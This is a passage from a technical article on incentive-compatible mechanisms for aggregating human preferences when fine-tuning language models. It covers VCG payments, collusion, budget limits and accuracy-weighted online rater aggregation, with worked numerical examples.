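Without group 1, the provider would train the model for group 2 alone and give A a probability of 27%. Group 2 would get 0.73, which leaves 0.62 after subtracting the KL penalty of 0.11. When both groups report honestly, the model stays at 50/50, so group 2 gets 0.50 and there is no penalty. Group 1 pays the difference between 0.62 and 0.50, which is 0.12. This is less than group 2's loss of 0.23 because group 1's presence also removes the penalty of 0.11.

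If group 1 claims to be twice its actual size, A's probability becomes 73%. Group 2 then gets only 0.27 and the penalty is again 0.11, so the total for everyone except group 1 falls to 0.16 and group 1 pays 0.46.

| Group 1's report | Probability of A | Group 1's value | Payment | What group 1 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 27% | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| True size | 50% | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
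| Double size | 73% | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Triple size | 88% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

If group 1 doubles its size, its value rises by 0.23 but its payment rises by 0.34, leaving it no better off than if it had stayed out.

The payment also deters lies about rewards. The group with milder tastes, which values A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, gained by reporting (1, 0) when there were no payments. Under the payment rule, it gets a value of 0.44 and pays 0.02 if it reports truthfully, which leaves a net value of 0.42, compared with 0.38 if it lies, since it then gets 0.50 but pays 0.12.

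These results assume that one unit of reward is worth one unit of money to every member of every group. Suppose it is worth two units of money to the members of group 1. The group then keeps 1.00 − 0.12 = 0.88 if it reports its true size and 1.46 − 0.46 = 1.00 if it reports double. Its best report is now twice its headcount, so the reported "size" measures how much the group is willing to pay rather than how many people it has. A provider that wants to weight groups by their number of members would still have to count them.

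The payments depend on how much the groups disagree and how far the model moves, not on the cost of training, although Sun and colleagues present them as a way to share that cost. In this example, two groups that both wanted A would pay 0.07 each, whatever the training run cost. The proof requires an objective that adds up the groups' values, which rules out maximising the reward of the worst-off group. It covers lies by one group at a time, not collusion between several.

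### How much choice the provider has over prices

Sun and colleagues show that a provider has little freedom to choose other payments that also make honesty the best choice. Under fairly general conditions, if two payment rules both make the same training rule strategyproof, what a group pays under each can differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. This property is called payment equivalence.

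Every possible lie puts a limit on prices. Suppose a group could be of type $s$ or type $t$, and honest reports by these types lead to the models $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$. To stop type $s$ from posing as type $t$, the extra charge for reporting $t$ over reporting $s$ must be at least what type $s$ would gain from $\pi_t$ over $\pi_s$. To stop type $t$ from posing as type $s$, the extra charge must be no more than what type $t$ gains from $\pi_t$ over $\pi_s$. As the two types become nearly identical, these limits converge on a single charge. Adding up these charges along a chain of small steps from one type to another then fixes the difference in price between any two reports.

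If group sizes are public and groups report only their rewards, such a chain always exists, because rewards can change gradually. Payment equivalence then holds for every training rule that has strategyproof payments.

Private sizes cause a problem because they are whole numbers and can't be changed in small steps. In the running example, the limits on the extra charge for reporting a size of 2 instead of 1 would alone allow any value from 0.23 to 0.46. Sun and colleagues get around this with a group that values all replies equally, because the reported size of such a group has no effect on the model. The chain can start with a group of size 1, change its rewards step by step from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), change its size to 2, and then restore the rewards to (1, 0). This fixes the extra charge at 0.34, the difference between the payments of 0.46 and 0.12 in the table.

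The argument works only if small changes in the reports lead to small changes in the model. Sun and colleagues prove that this holds for the KL and χ² penalties, and more generally for smooth penalties that curve strongly enough.

If the provider never wants to pay a group, payment equivalence also makes the affine-maximiser payments the lowest possible. A group that values all replies equally pays zero under the rule. A discount could not depend on a group's own report, so it would also apply to this group and make its payment negative. The provider can only add a fee, and the fee must not push an honest group's utility below zero. Given group 2's report in the running example, the provider could charge group 1 a fee of up to 0.38.

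In other cases, any fee has to be very small. Suppose the reference model gives a reply a probability of 1%. One group wants only this reply, and an equally large group wants only the alternative. The first group's expected reward is at most 0.01, and so is any fee. A provider that wants to keep honest groups at or above zero therefore has to charge close to the affine-maximiser payment here.

### When the provider misreads the rewards

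The proof assumes that the provider uses exactly the rewards that the groups report. In practice, the provider estimates a group's value from a sample of replies, and other errors can occur. Sun and colleagues prove that if the provider uses a noisy version of each reward model, in which no reward is off by more than $\varepsilon$, group $i$ can gain at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ by misreporting its rewards.

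The factor of 2 comes from comparing two models. The honest report leads to the model that is best for the noisy rewards. Its true value to each member can be up to $\varepsilon$ lower than the provider calculates, and the true value of the model that a lie would produce can be up to $\varepsilon$ higher. By the same reasoning, if reports are honest, the true training objective falls short of its maximum by at most $2\varepsilon$ times the total number of members.

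If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the error is at most 0.05, a member can gain up to 0.10 from the group's lie. Sun and colleagues argue that groups will tend to be honest if the effort of finding and carrying out a good lie outweighs the group's maximum gain, $2w_i\varepsilon$, where $w_i$ is the group's size and $\varepsilon$ is the error bound. This argument is weaker for large groups, because a group of 10,000 could gain up to 1,000, yet finding the lie need not take more work than it would for a group of 10.

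*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies a system that estimates each participant's costs from their feedback and then calculates VCG payments from the estimates. Honesty is only approximately the best choice. The possible gain from lying, the possible loss to an honest participant and the shortfall in total welfare all depend on the size of the learning error.

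### The extra training runs

To calculate $p_i$, the provider needs $\pi_{-i}$, the model it would have trained without group $i$. It therefore has to train one extra model for each group. With ten groups, it trains eleven models, ten of them only to calculate payments. MOSAIC needs no extra training to price a single reply, because it can reweight the same list of candidates, leaving out each advertiser in turn. Sun and colleagues propose two shortcuts for fine-tuning, but each gives up part of the guarantee.

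One approximation uses the intermediate models that developers usually save during the main training run. The provider replaces $\pi_{-i}$ with the saved model that is best for everyone except group $i$. This takes no extra training, and the payment cannot be negative because the final model is one of the candidates. But group $i$'s report affects the whole run, including the saved models the provider chooses from, so honesty may no longer be the group's best choice. Sun and colleagues accept this but argue that a report's effect on the saved models is too complex for a group to exploit in practice.

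In the running example, however, this shortcut is easy to exploit. If the group with milder tastes reports honestly, training lowers the probability of A from 50% to 35%. The final model is better for group 2 than any earlier one, so the mild group pays nothing and keeps its full value of 0.44. If the mild group lies and reports (1, 0), the model stays at 50/50 throughout. The provider then has no other model to compare it with, so the group again pays nothing but keeps 0.50. The shortcut has removed the payment that was supposed to deter this lie. A real training run has many more replies and is harder to predict, but the group in this example can gain by exaggerating without predicting anything.

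The alternative is to train a model without group $i$ but stop early. Group $i$'s report doesn't affect this shorter run, so honesty is still its best choice. Suppose the run without group 1 stops when the probability of A has fallen to 40% instead of 27%. Group 1's payment drops from 0.12 to 0.08 if it is honest and from 0.46 to 0.42 if it claims double its size. Both payments fall by 0.04, so group 1 still pays 0.34 more if it lies.

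Besides requiring extra compute, this method can produce negative payments. This can happen when a half-trained model is worse for the other groups than the final model, especially if all the groups want similar things. If both groups wanted A and the shorter run had raised its probability to only 55%, the provider would pay each group about 0.01.

*Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in distributed optimisation, in which several participants solve a problem together but keep their cost functions private. VCG payments make honesty the best choice but take a long time to compute. A faster pricing method solves the problem only once but loses this guarantee. The paper's defence of the method is also that lies are hard to profit from in complex tasks. Nobody has yet measured how much either shortcut distorts payments in fine-tuning.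 Sun and colleagues leave this to future work, along with whether any faster method could keep all the guarantees.

### Tests with Llama 2

Sun and colleagues tested the mechanism on two tasks with Llama 2 7B. In the first, the model acted as an assistant, and one group wanted harmless replies while the other wanted humorous ones. In the second, the model summarised Reddit posts, and the groups cared about faithfulness to the post and the summary's general quality. An existing reward model represented each group, with all rewards rescaled from 0 to 1. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

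Group 1 tried two kinds of lie. It either multiplied its size by a factor α, or it reported the rewards

$$\tilde r_1 = \beta r_1 + (1 - \beta)\, r_2$$

With β = 1, this report is truthful. With β = 2, the group reports twice its own reward minus the other group's, so it lowers its scores for replies that the other group likes. Unlike exaggerating its size, this lie requires the group to know something about the other group's preferences.

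Both lies gave group 1 a model it liked better, so it would have gained from lying if there were no payments. With the payments, truthful reporting gave the highest utility in every case.

To save compute, the researchers trained one model on each of the two rewards instead of training a new model for every set of reports. They then merged the two models by averaging their parameters in different proportions, a technique called Rewarded Soups. They treated the best model in the resulting finite set as the "optimal" one and calculated the payments from the same set, which required no extra training.

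This design also made the main result almost certain, because the proof that honesty is best works for any fixed set of models, as long as the provider finds the best one in the set. The tests are better evidence that groups gain by lying when they aren't charged for influence, because they use real reward models. They don't show how the payments perform when training stops short of the optimum or when the provider uses one of the shortcuts. A real provider would also have to train the models it merges on the groups' reported rewards, so a lie could change which models are in the set.

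Further tests with three groups show how expensive a lie can become. They use scores from an earlier paper on models that balance helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The groups have sizes of 4, 5 and 3, and the group of 4, which wants helpfulness, misreports its size:

| Claimed size as a multiple of the true size | Group's value | Payment | Utility | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.51 |
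| 1 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

In every row, the group's utility is social welfare minus 6.51, the welfare the other groups could have had without it. A lie therefore lowers the group's utility by exactly as much as it lowers social welfare. Claiming to be 1.5 times its size makes no difference, because the provider still picks the same model from the finite set.

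A group loses very little utility by lying slightly about its rewards, as a simulation with invented preferences shows. The simulation had five groups and ten possible replies, and one group moved a small amount of its reported reward from its least favourite reply to its favourite. Over 100,000 random cases, a shift of 0.01 raised the group's value by 0.0087 on average and lowered its utility by 0.0008. A shift of 0.001 raised its value by 0.0011 and lowered its utility by 0.00001, a loss nearly 80 times smaller for a lie ten times smaller.

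This pattern follows from the proof, in which a group's utility peaks when it reports honestly. The utility curve is flat at its peak, so the payments give groups a strong reason to avoid large lies but almost no reason to avoid small ones. Even a slight error in calculating the payments could make a small lie profitable.

### Charging raters for their opinions

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies VCG payments at an earlier stage, when raters judge individual answers. Each rater assigns a probability to every answer to a question instead of picking the best one. A report of (0.6, 0.4) expresses a slight preference for the first of two answers. The developer pools these reports into a single distribution, draws the "preferred" answer from it and trains the model on the result.

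Park and colleagues consider a family of pooling rules, in which the pooled probability of answer $a$ is proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_i P_i(a)^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $P_i(a)$ is the probability that rater $i$ reports. With α = 1 this is the plain average. As α approaches zero, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the log-linear rule of the token auction with equal bids. When α is very negative, only the lowest probability that any rater gave to an answer counts.

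Without charges, a single rater can manipulate such a rule. In the paper's example, one rater's true opinion is (0.6, 0.4) and all the others report (0.2, 0.8). The rule takes the lowest probability reported for each option and rescales these minimums to sum to 1. If the lone rater reports honestly, the minimums are 0.2 and 0.4, and the pooled opinion is (1/3, 2/3). If that rater instead reports about (0.87, 0.13), the minimums are 0.2 and 0.13, and the pooled opinion becomes (0.6, 0.4), which matches the rater's true opinion however many others disagree.

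To prevent this, Park and colleagues assume that a rater's loss is the distance $d$ between his true opinion and the pooled one, plus any charge. The charge is again the harm done to the others:

$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, \text{pooled}) - \min_q \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, q)$$

(The paper prints $P_i$ in this formula, but the context shows that $P_j$ is meant.) They prove that each rater then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. They also show that each pooling rule in the family minimises the raters' total distance from the pooled opinion, for a suitable measure of distance.

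Suppose two raters hold the opinions (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8) about two answers, and their reports are pooled by the geometric mean. The distance that matches this pooling rule is the KL divergence with the pooled opinion as its first argument. If both raters report honestly, the first answer gets a pooled probability of 38%. The first rater's distance is then 0.10 and his charge is 0.09, for a total loss of 0.18 after rounding. He could get exactly the result he wants by reporting (0.9, 0.1), which would reduce his distance to zero but raise his charge, and so his total loss, to 0.38.

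This scheme needs no extra training runs. To work out a rater's charge, the developer only has to find the best pooled opinion without that rater, which is a small calculation when a question has few answers. However, the guarantee covers only the pooled opinion on each question. The model's final behaviour also depends on the reference model and on how the model generalises from one question to others, so a rater who cares about that behaviour may still have a reason to misreport.

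Collecting the charges would be difficult, because honest raters can only lose money under this rule. Park and colleagues suggest that a government agency could impose the charges through taxes, or that AI companies could build them into raters' pay. A fixed wage would not affect the incentives, since it does not depend on what a rater reports. In the example, a wage of 0.18 would offset the first rater's loss.

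Many hired raters probably care little about how the model turns out, though, and the charge gives them a reason to misreport. A rater who only wants to keep his wage does best to avoid the charge by reporting whatever he expects the others to report. In the example, the first rater would pay nothing if he copied the second rater's (0.2, 0.8). The developer would then lose the differences of opinion that the scheme was meant to capture. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions an older family of payments, peer prediction, designed to elicit honest subjective judgements when nobody can check them against a correct answer.

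## What payments cannot achieve

VCG payments make honesty each party's best choice only if the provider maximises a sum of the parties' values, someone outside the group keeps the money, the parties act separately, and each can pay its bill. Any of these conditions can easily fail when the parties share a model, and the known remedies are all partial.

### Objectives that are not sums

When a provider maximises a sum of the groups' values, a large group can outweigh a small one almost completely. The provider might therefore prefer to maximise Nash welfare, the product of those values, or to train with MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off group. Sun and colleagues point out that their payment works for neither.

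The VCG payment works by adding everyone else's value to the group's own. A product of the groups' values has no separate part for everyone else, because how much a gain for the others increases the product depends on the group's own value, which only the group knows.

This rules out VCG, but some other payment might still work. There is a general test, called cycle monotonicity, which goes back to Rochet. Write $v_t(\pi_s)$ for the value that a group of true type $t$ gets from the model that follows from report $s$, with the other groups' reports fixed. Strategyproof payments exist if and only if, for every cycle of types $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_k, t_{k+1} = t_1$,

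$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \big[ v_{t_j}(\pi_{t_j}) - v_{t_j}(\pi_{t_{j+1}}) \big] \ge 0$$

In words, if every type in the cycle swapped its own model for the next type's, their total value must not rise.

Suppose a group could be one of three types, and a compromise-minded provider always gives it its second-favourite reply:

| True type | Value of X | Value of Y | Value of Z | Reply the group gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
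| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | X |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | Y |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | Z |

Type 1 would gain 0.4 by posing as type 2, so report 2 must cost at least 0.4 more than report 1. Likewise, report 3 must cost at least 0.4 more than report 2, and report 1 at least 0.4 more than report 3. Report 1 would then have to cost at least 1.2 more than itself, so no prices can keep all three types honest. Checking the types in pairs would miss this, because prices can keep any two of them honest. With only types 1 and 2, for example, a price difference between 0.4 and 0.6 keeps both honest.

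Each possible lie limits how much the prices of two reports can differ. If every cycle passes the test, the proof uses these limits to construct the payments. The provider picks one report as a starting point and gives every other report the tightest price that any chain of these limits allows. Soumalias and colleagues rely on the same test for MOSAIC's payments.

Both fairness objectives can fail it. Suppose the groups report values in money and there is no KL penalty. Group 2 values A and B at (0, 1), and group 1's values are either (1, 0) or (3, 1). Nash welfare gives A a probability of 50% in the first case and 25% in the second. The rule for the worst-off group gives 50% and 0%, because group 1 is never the worse-off group when its values are (3, 1). Under both rules, group 1 gets A less often when it cares twice as much about getting A instead of B.

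No price can fix this. Under Nash welfare, the (3, 1) type would gain 0.5 by reporting (1, 0), so reporting (1, 0) must cost at least 0.5 more than reporting (3, 1). But then the (1, 0) type would report (3, 1), because it would lose only 0.25 in value and save at least 0.5 in payment. The contradiction disappears in this example if every group's favourite reply is really worth 1 in money, but rescaling the reports doesn't make that true.

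A provider that wants to protect a weak group can instead keep the sum and give that group a larger weight in it. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2016) includes such weights in its definition of an affine maximiser. Each group then pays the weighted harm it causes the others, divided by its own weight, and honest reporting is still its best strategy. But the provider has to fix the weights before the reports come in. If it then raised the weight of whichever group seemed worst off, groups would have a reason to seem badly off. For other training rules, Sun and colleagues describe checking cycle monotonicity as complex and leave the search for a simpler condition to future work.

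### Where the surplus goes

In the running example, each group pays 0.12, so the provider collects 0.24. A company that sells fine-tuning would be happy to keep the money, but hospitals that jointly own a model would want it back.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that, when the parties' values are unrestricted, no strategyproof mechanism that always picks the outcome with the highest total value has payments that always sum to zero. The parties therefore cannot, in general, get back all the money they pay. The proof builds on *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green, 1977), which showed that the only truthful and efficient mechanisms are those of the type Groves proposed. These charge each party the VCG payment plus or minus an amount that does not depend on that party's own report. Holmstrom (1979)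 extended this result to narrower sets of preferences, provided the sets are smoothly connected.

Such rebates cannot balance the payments in the running example. Suppose each group wants either A or B. The groups pay 0.13 in total if they agree and 0.24 if they disagree. Group 1's rebate may depend only on group 2's report, and group 2's only on group 1's, so there are four possible rebates. The two cases of agreement (both want A, or both want B) together use each rebate once, and so do the two cases of disagreement. The rebates therefore have the same sum over either pair of cases. But the payments sum to 0.27 over the first pair and 0.48 over the second, so the rebates cannot equal the payments in all four cases.

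Handing the payments back in equal shares can make lying profitable, because each group recovers half of its own payment. If both groups are honest, each gets its 0.12 back and keeps 0.50. If group 1 claims double its size, it pays 0.46 and group 2 pays 0.08, so each gets back 0.27. Group 1 then ends up with 0.73 − 0.46 + 0.27 = 0.54, compared with 0.50 if it is honest.

A more careful rebate returns part of the money without this effect. For each party, the mechanism in Cavallo's *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* calculates the smallest total it could have collected given the others' reports, and pays that party an equal share of it. In the running example, the groups would pay at least 0.107 in total whatever group 1 reported, so group 1 gets back about 0.05. By symmetry, group 2 gets the same, and the provider keeps a little over half of the surplus.

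*Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) studies yes-or-no projects, such as a bridge, and proves that rebates can shrink the share of possible welfare lost to leftover payments towards zero as the number of participants, n, grows. The proven bound on this loss falls only in proportion to 1/log log n, though, and log log n is about 2.6 for a million participants. The paper also allows rules that leave some participants worse off for taking part. For three participants, the best possible rule guarantees two thirds of the ideal welfare, and a shared model with a handful of owners is much closer to this case than to that of a very large group.

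Another way to balance the budget is to ignore one participant's preferences. Nath and Sandholm prove that if a deterministic, strategyproof mechanism always balances its budget and treats all alternatives alike, it must have a "sink", a participant whose preferences have no effect on the choice. The sink can safely receive everyone else's payments because it can't influence the choice to increase them. The theorem doesn't strictly cover fine-tuning, since a KL penalty favours some replies over others, but using a sink still works there.

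Suppose the provider tosses a coin to decide which of the two groups to ignore. It trains the model for the other group, which gets its favourite answer 73% of the time and pays a KL penalty of 0.11, which goes to the ignored group. On average, each group ends up with 0.50 instead of 0.38, but the model has moved away from the reference needlessly, and the provider's objective drops from 1 to 0.89.

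This loss matters less in larger groups, because the worst-case loss per participant in mechanisms with a sink shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Nath and Sandholm also tested groups of 10 to 210 people drawn from real ratings of films and jokes. With a randomly chosen sink, the average loss was between 5 and almost 100 times smaller than the worst-case figure. The choice of sink must not depend on the reports in a way that participants can exploit. Nath and Sandholm show that a rule is not strategyproof if it looks for a sink whose report could not have changed the result.

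Payments can also sum to exactly zero if the parties all know how likely each set of preferences is. Reporting preferences honestly is then each party's best choice only on average, and only if the others are honest. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) notes that this weaker condition, called *Bayesian* incentive compatibility, is a common way around the impossibility. Groups that fine-tune a model together for the first time seem unlikely to have this shared knowledge.

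### Balanced payments without truthfulness

*Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) describes a scheme whose payments do balance. Each party has a private model. A host collects all the models' predictions on a public dataset and combines them into a weighted average. Each party receives some of the combined predictions and fine-tunes its own model on them. The parties don't have to agree on a single model, so the conflict between A and B doesn't arise.

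Hu and colleagues measure a party's contribution by its Shapley value, which is what the party adds to a coalition, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. Here the Shapley value equals the party's average weight in the combined prediction. A party can pay for extra predictions, and the host divides the payment among the other parties in proportion to their contributions. Suppose three parties contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third pays 1. The first receives 0.625 and the second receives 0.375. The third gets extra predictions worth 1.25 under the scheme.

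Hu and colleagues claim that the scheme is fair, that it is approximately individually rational, and that at least one party receives the full set of predictions, but they don't claim that it is truthful. A party's share depends on its weight, so any party that can raise its weight has a reason to do so. If the host gave more weight to confident predictions, for example, a party could gain by overstating its confidence. The scheme doesn't contradict Green and Laffont, because it gives up truthfulness, the property that makes balance difficult.

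### Collusion and false identities

Strategyproofness only rules out gains from lying alone. Two groups that lie together can gain a lot.

Suppose two groups want A and one wants B, each with a true size of 1. The table shows what happens to one of the A-groups, depending on what both of them claim, while the B-group stays honest:

| This A-group claims | The other A-group claims | Probability of A | This group pays | This group keeps |
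|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1 | 95% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 3 | 95% | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 3 | 99% | 0.10 | 0.89 |

If only one of the two groups that prefer A triples its reported size, it ends up worse off. If both do, each gets a model that almost always answers A and pays slightly less than it would have paid for reporting honestly. This happens because the provider charges each group for the harm to everyone else, but counts the other group's gain from a higher probability of A three times. The inflated gain cancels most of the harm to the B-group and most of the larger KL penalty. What the B-group keeps falls from 0.19 to less than 0.01, and the provider's true objective falls from 1.62 to 1.34.

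The table also shows a weakness in the conspiracy. If one A-group triples its claim, the other does better by staying honest (0.92 instead of 0.89), and the liar is left with 0.45. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so strangers who cannot check each other's reports may not be able to collude. Departments of one company can collude, as can hospitals with a common owner, and groups like these are the most likely to share a model.

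A single group can avoid the dilemma by registering under several names instead of finding an accomplice. In the earlier example, one group wants A and another wants B, each of size 1. If the first group reports honestly, it keeps 0.38 after payment. If it claims a size of 6 under one name, it pays 1.27 and ends up below zero. If it registers as two groups of size 3 instead, the model is the same, but the two names together pay only 0.20 and the group keeps 0.79. With three names of size 3, it pays 0.02 in total and keeps 0.98, because no single name makes much difference to the model.

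Checking headcounts doesn't solve the problem either, because a group can pay less by splitting. If a group of two wants A and a group of one wants B, the larger group pays 0.46 when it registers as one group. If it registers as two groups of one, it pays 0.22 for the same model, and every headcount is correct. The provider would also have to establish which groups are really independent.

Even with independent groups and correct headcounts, some collusion remains profitable. Suppose two groups of size 1 value A at 0.7 and B at 0.3 and face one B-group. Each keeps 0.46 if both report honestly and 0.48 if both report (1, 0). This gain is far smaller than the gain from misreporting sizes, so verification is still worthwhile.

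### Parties that cannot pay

Quasi-linear utility assumes that a party can pay any price that is worth paying, but many parties have a fixed budget. Suppose group 1 in the running example can spend only 0.05. If it reports honestly, it owes 0.12, which it cannot afford. It does better to pretend that it hardly cares by reporting (0.7, 0.3). The model then answers A 35% of the time, and the group is left with 0.34 after paying 0.02, compared with 0.27 if it stays out.

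If the provider capped each bill at the group's budget, the result would be worse. A group with a budget of 0.12 could triple its claimed size, get A 88% of the time and still pay 0.12.

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in auctions. When bidders have budgets, a truthful auction cannot maximise the sum of values, so researchers aim for Pareto optimality instead, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off. *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits* (Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan, 2012) considers a seller with two or more identical items and at least two bidders, each with a private value per item and a private budget. It proves that no deterministic auction can be strategyproof, individually rational and always Pareto optimal unless the seller pays out more than it collects.

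Dobzinski and colleagues start their proof from the case in which everyone knows the budgets. In that case, an ascending auction called the clinching auction has all these properties. As the price rises, bidders reduce their demand. As soon as the other bidders together want fewer items than are available, a bidder secures the leftover items at the current price. Dobzinski and colleagues show that with two bidders, no other deterministic auction has all these properties.

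The clinching auction is no longer truthful when budgets are private. A bidder can delay reporting a drop in its demand, which makes its rival pay more for the items the rival is securing. The rival then has less money for the remaining items, so the first bidder gets them at a lower price. Since the clinching auction was the only candidate, no auction meets the requirements when budgets are private.

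The result does not hold when each bidder wants only one item. *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (2009) also presents a randomised mechanism that is truthful and Pareto optimal with private budgets, though for a good that the seller can divide into any fractions. But *Auctions with Heterogeneous Items and Budget Limits* (Dütting, Henzinger and Starnberger, 2012) shows that when the items differ and bidders may value them in any way, no mechanism, deterministic or randomised, has all the properties, even if everyone knows the budgets.

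Groups that value many different replies resemble these last bidders. But the theorems concern items that each go to a single bidder, whereas all the groups share one model, so the theorems suggest a similar problem for fine-tuning without proving one.

A provider with enough money could avoid the problem of limited budgets by paying the groups. In the running example, it could drop the charge and pay each group the other's reported value minus the KL penalty. An honest group would receive 0.50 and have 1.00 in total, while one that doubled its claimed size would have 0.89. Neither group would need any money, but the provider would pay them a combined 1.00 on top of the cost of training.

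## Human raters who misreport to steer online preference learning, from 2024

The payments described so far suit organisations that report their preferences once, before training. Raters, however, expect to be paid rather than charged, and a developer may ask them every week to compare the latest model's replies. Repeated rounds give a rater more chances to misreport, but they also give the developer a track record to use in place of money. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) proposes a mechanism that gives raters who prove accurate more influence over later rounds.

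### The game and its measure of success

In each round, the current model writes two replies to each of several prompts, and every rater sees every pair. Rater $i$ privately believes that the first reply is better with probability $P_i$, and reports a number $\hat P_i$ that may differ from it. The developer takes a weighted average of the reports, trains the model on the result and releases it. The developer then learns from customers' experience which reply was better, and adjusts the raters' weights for the next round. Hao and Duan call this a dynamic Bayesian game, because it runs over many rounds and each rater's belief is private.

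According to Hao and Duan, developers currently give all raters equal weight, so a rater can exaggerate without penalty. The same is true under Park and colleagues' pooling rules when raters aren't charged. If one rater believes the first reply is better with probability 0.8 and another believes it with probability 0.4, the second can lower the average from 0.6 to his own 0.4 by reporting 0.

Hao and Duan judge a mechanism by its regret. Write $\bar P^t$ for the pooled report in round $t$, and let $p^t$ be 1 if the first reply proved better and 0 otherwise. With one prompt per round, the regret after $T$ rounds is

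$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\bar P^t - p^t)^2 - \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} (P_i^t - p^t)^2$$

Regret is the total squared error of the pooled reports minus that of the rater who proved most accurate. A good mechanism brings the average regret per round towards zero.

Weighting raters equally can fail even when everyone is honest. If one rater out of ten is always right and the other nine are always certain of the wrong answer, the pooled report is off by 0.9 every time. Because the developer never learns which rater to trust, the regret grows by 0.81 per round and reaches 81 after 100 rounds.

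### Weights that reward accuracy

All raters start with a weight of 1. After each round, the developer multiplies each rater's weight by a factor that depends on that rater's squared error:

$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t \left(1 - \alpha\,(\hat P_i^t - p^t)^2\right)$$

With several prompts per round, it uses the average squared error. The step size $\alpha$ sets how harshly it punishes mistakes. Here are two rounds with two honest raters, one prompt per round and $\alpha = 0.4$:

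| Round | Rater 1 reports | Rater 2 reports | Pooled report | Better reply | Rater 1's new weight | Rater 2's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | First | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.49 | Second | 0.95 | 0.69 |

Rater 1 was closer to the truth both times, so she enters the third round with 58% of the total weight.

Hao and Duan assume that each rater wants as much weight as possible, added up over all rounds. Honesty is then the best choice because of a property of squared errors. If a rater believes $P$ and reports $\hat P$, the error he expects is

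$$(\hat P - P)^2 + P(1-P)$$

He cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only if he tells the truth. In round 1, rater 2 expects an error of 0.24 if he honestly reports 0.4 and 0.40 if he reports 0. Lying would therefore cut his expected weight from 0.90 to 0.84.

With $N$ raters and a step size of $\alpha = \frac{2}{3}\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$, the regret is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

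so the average per round shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. In the example with nine hopeless raters, the regret after 100 rounds is about 9.5 instead of 81, well under the guaranteed maximum of 32.

The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. Someone who always reports 50% has an error of 0.25 per round. With five raters, the bound on average regret falls below 0.25 only after 116 rounds, or more than two years at the weekly pace Hao and Duan give as an example.

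The benchmark is also modest, because the raters' average can be more accurate than any one rater. Suppose the first reply is better in round 1 and the second in round 2. One rater reports 1 and then 0.6, and another reports 0.4 and then 0. Each has a total squared error of 0.36, but their plain average has a total of 0.18. A mechanism that gradually shifts all the weight to one rater loses this advantage.

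### Accuracy rules that invite lies

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) extends the mechanism to people who report on traffic or radio signals from their phones. It also shows that several familiar ways of weighting raters by accuracy encourage misreporting.

One of these is expectation-maximisation (EM), which crowdsourcing platforms use when they don't know the right answers. It alternates between estimating the answers from the raters' votes and re-estimating each rater's reliability from how often they agreed with those answers. Suppose EM starts by assuming that each of three raters is right 70% of the time, and two of them choose reply A. The estimated probability that the third rater is right is 93% if he also chooses A and 30% if he chooses B, so he gets a higher reliability estimate by joining the majority, whichever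 reply he thinks is better.

EM's regret can also grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If one rater is always right and all the others always give the opposite answer, EM may output the majority's answer every time, for an error of 1 per round. The comparison is a little unfair, since Hao and Duan's mechanism uses the true outcome and EM does not.

Checking reports against the outcome isn't enough to make raters honest, though. In another of their examples, a rater gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who is 60% sure expects a weight of 0.3 if she says so and 0.6 if she claims to be 80% sure.

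Hedge, a standard online learning method, creates a subtler incentive to misreport. It multiplies each weight by $\exp(-\eta \times \text{error})$, which for small errors is almost the same as multiplying by $1 - \eta \times \text{error}$, but because the exponential is curved, raters gain by exaggerating. With $\eta = 1$, a rater who is 80% sure does best by reporting about 90%. With $\eta = 0.1$, the best report is about 81%, so the incentive nearly disappears when the developer adjusts weights slowly.

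The 2026 paper also allows for mistakes in the later check. If the recorded outcome is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the reports, a rater's best report differs from their true belief by at most $\varepsilon$. For example, with an error rate of 10%, the best report for a rater who is 90% sure is 82%.

A newcomer can also overtake an established rater. With five raters and 500 rounds, a newcomer who starts with half the established rater's weight, but whose average error is 0.1 lower, needs at most 130 rounds to overtake them.

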